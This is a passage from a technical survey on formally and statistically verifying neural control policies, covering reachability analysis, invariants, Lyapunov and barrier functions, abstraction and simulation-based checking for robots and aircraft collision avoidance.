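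The proof for observation error in the previous section avoided this problem by assuming that the robot starts in exactly the expert's state. We can relax that assumption if we know how fast displacements grow. If one step multiplies a displacement by at most g when the action is the same, and the initial displacement is d, the policy needs a radius of at least dgᵗ around the expert's state at step t. For d = 0.01 and g = 0.9, the displacement shrinks, so a radius of 0.01 is enough for the whole run. If g is 1.1 instead, the required radius at step 100 is about 138. Analyzing the network alone cannot provide g, because g depends on the environment.

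When displacements grow by themselves, keeping the action unchanged lets them keep growing. The policy a = −0.3s turns the rule above into sₜ₊₁ = 0.8sₜ, so the displacement shrinks by 20% per step. It does this by choosing a different action at 0.01 than at 0. A policy that balances a pole also has to push one way when the pole leans left and the other way when it leans right. A proof that it takes the same action throughout a ball around the upright position is therefore also a proof that it fails to correct any lean within that ball.

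### Following all runs forwards

*Forward reachability* starts with all permitted initial states and computes a set that contains every state the system could be in after one step, then after two, and so on. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe states, no run of that length is unsafe. The sets usually also include states the system can't reach, so an overlap doesn't prove that a collision can happen.

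The excess can build up quickly. Suppose the true set is a square that turns by 45 degrees at each step without growing. At each step, the program turns its previous box by the same angle and encloses the result in a new upright box. The sides of each new box are √2 times as long as those of the previous one, so after ten steps they are 32 times as long as the sides of the true square.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, address this with CLIPPER, which combines the network and the equations of motion for all time steps into one computation. Like α,β-CROWN, it uses linear bounds with branch and bound, but it can also split the set of possible states partway through a run. They tested it on 12 standard problems, 8 of which have a true safety claim. CLIPPER proved 6 of the 8, in times ranging from half a second for a cruise-control task to 865 seconds for a navigation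 task. CORA, an established tool, proved 5 of them and was faster on 3. Neither tool could prove the claims for a 12-dimensional quadrotor or for spacecraft docking.

These proofs need an equation for the next state, limits on any disturbances and a fixed number of steps, which was between 10 and 50 in the tests. Akinwande and colleagues replaced continuous motion with a simple step-by-step approximation, as the benchmark's organisers recommend, so the results apply to the approximation. The controllers in this setting output quantities, such as a force, instead of choosing from a list of actions.

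Disturbances complicate a backward search because one state can then have several successors. To show that a system avoids a collision, we need all the states from which it *may* collide, whereas to show that it reaches a goal, we need states from which it *must* get there. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, compute both kinds of set and combine them with forward analysis. They report better performance than earlier methods, but their method requires the same kind of model.

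### Sets that no run can leave

Following runs forwards covers only a fixed number of steps, while an *inductive invariant* covers all of them. It is a set of states that contains every permitted start and no unsafe state, and every step from a state in the set stays in the set. The system therefore never leaves the set or reaches an unsafe state. The argument for toy Pong, where a ball in the upper half of the screen always returns there, is similar.

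A robot advances 3 metres per step and stops once it is 2 metres or less from a wall. From 10 metres away, it goes to 7, 4 and 1, then stays there. Its distance from the wall is always positive, but "the distance is positive" is not an inductive invariant, because a robot at 2.5 metres would drive into the wall. The set {10, 7, 4, 1} is an inductive invariant. Finding a suitable set is usually the hard part, and checking it requires a model of one step of motion.

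A *Lyapunov function* is one way to find such a set. It assigns each state a number that decreases with every step except at the target state. For the rule sₜ₊₁ = 0.8sₜ, the function V(s) = s² works because each step multiplies it by 0.64. A run that starts in the region where V(s) ≤ 1 therefore stays there, so the region is an invariant. In several dimensions, engineers often use V(s) = sᵀPs, where P is a matrix, and the region is an ellipsoid.

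Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, computed such ellipsoids for a cart-pole and a quadrotor. The controllers were linear rather than neural, and the proof used a linear approximation of the motion. The certified controller failed on the real quadrotor with a large fan blowing at it. The mathematics was correct, but the certificate assumed that the approximation was exact and that there was no wind.

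A *barrier function* has simpler requirements than a Lyapunov function, because the system doesn't have to approach a target. The function must be positive at every permitted starting state and negative in every unsafe state, and the dynamics must never take it from positive to negative. Engineers can also use a barrier while the system runs, by replacing any action that would cross it.

If nobody can write down a suitable function, a second neural network can learn one, but proving that the learned function meets its conditions across the relevant states is another verification problem. Marzari and colleagues conclude that these methods move the burden of verification rather than remove it. They also note that *shields*, programs that block unsafe actions at run time, have so far worked mainly in small environments with discrete states.

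### Grouping states

*Policy predicate abstraction* replaces infinitely many states with a few groups. An engineer chooses some conditions, such as "the distance is more than 2 metres", and states that satisfy the same conditions belong to the same group. A program then draws an arrow from one group to another if the policy's action can take at least one state in the first to a state in the second. If no path of arrows leads from a starting group to an unsafe one, the system is safe for any number of steps.

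The robot that moves 3 metres at a time shows how this can raise a false alarm. If all distances above 2 metres form one group, that group contains 2.5 metres, so it gets an arrow to "collision", even though no run from 10 metres passes through 2.5. Adding conditions that separate 10, 7 and 4 from the other distances fixes this, but each new condition can double the number of groups.

Once the groups exist and the arrows between them are drawn, which takes both a network verifier and a model of the motion, ordinary *model checking* applies. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes it as exploring every possible execution of a discrete model, which either confirms the property or produces a run that violates it.

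A 2019 analysis of Horizontal CAS, a simpler relative of ACAS Xu, used grid cells as its groups. According to Bak and Tran, it proved the system safe at a single pair of speeds, using 74 million cells and 227 processor-hours. Their own method handled the same pair of speeds in 61 seconds, with larger networks. But their proof assumes no sensor error, inexact turns or slow pilots, all of which the grouping method can allow for.

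### Counting failures in simulation

*Statistical checking* runs the complete system many times from random starts. If 459 independent runs contain no failure, we can be 99% confident that the probability of failure is at most 1%. The calculation is the same for any size of network, and the engineer needs only a simulator of the environment, not equations for it.

Curcio and colleagues use this check during training. They begin with a small region of starting states, train a neural policy until it passes with 99% confidence and a 1% limit, then enlarge the region and repeat. The final regions were 6.14 times as large as the Lyapunov ellipsoid for the cart-pole and 224 times as large for the quadrotor. If both figures are ratios of volume, each corresponds to making the ellipsoid about 57% longer in every direction, because the cart-pole has 4 dimensions and the quadrotor has 12.

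The trained policies completed the course on the real quadrotor even with the fan on. Policies from the first stage of training had passed the same statistical check on the smaller region but failed to finish a course in a more detailed simulator. The guarantee applies only to the simulator, the range of starts and disturbances, and the run length that the engineers chose.

A limit of 1% is also much too high for aircraft. About 1 in 88,000 of Bak and Tran's random encounters at equal altitude ended in a collision. The ACAS Xu networks would therefore pass a test of 459 such encounters more than 99% of the time. An engineer would need about 405,000 encounters to have a 99% chance of seeing at least one collision.

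### The case for checking one decision at a time

All of these methods need some description of the environment, and a proof can fail in practice because the description is wrong. A pointwise certificate avoids this problem because it covers only the network. If a network outputs "left" throughout a ball of observations, it does so in any wind, on any surface and in any aircraft. If a drone gets a heavier battery, the closed-loop proof has to be redone with new equations of motion, but the pointwise proof remains valid as long as the network is the same.

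For some policies there is no adequate model, as Bastani and colleagues found with Atari Pong. A policy that reads camera images would need a model of what the camera shows in every state the robot could reach. Marzari and colleagues point out that existing network verifiers, which they regard as the most mature tools for learned policies, can check single decisions directly.

Pointwise checks can also help diagnose a failure that a closed-loop search has found. In encounter D, an engineer could check the network at the states just before and after the advisory flips from weak left to strong right, treating −180 and 180 degrees as the same direction. That would test Bak and Tran's explanation without another search through millions of encounters.
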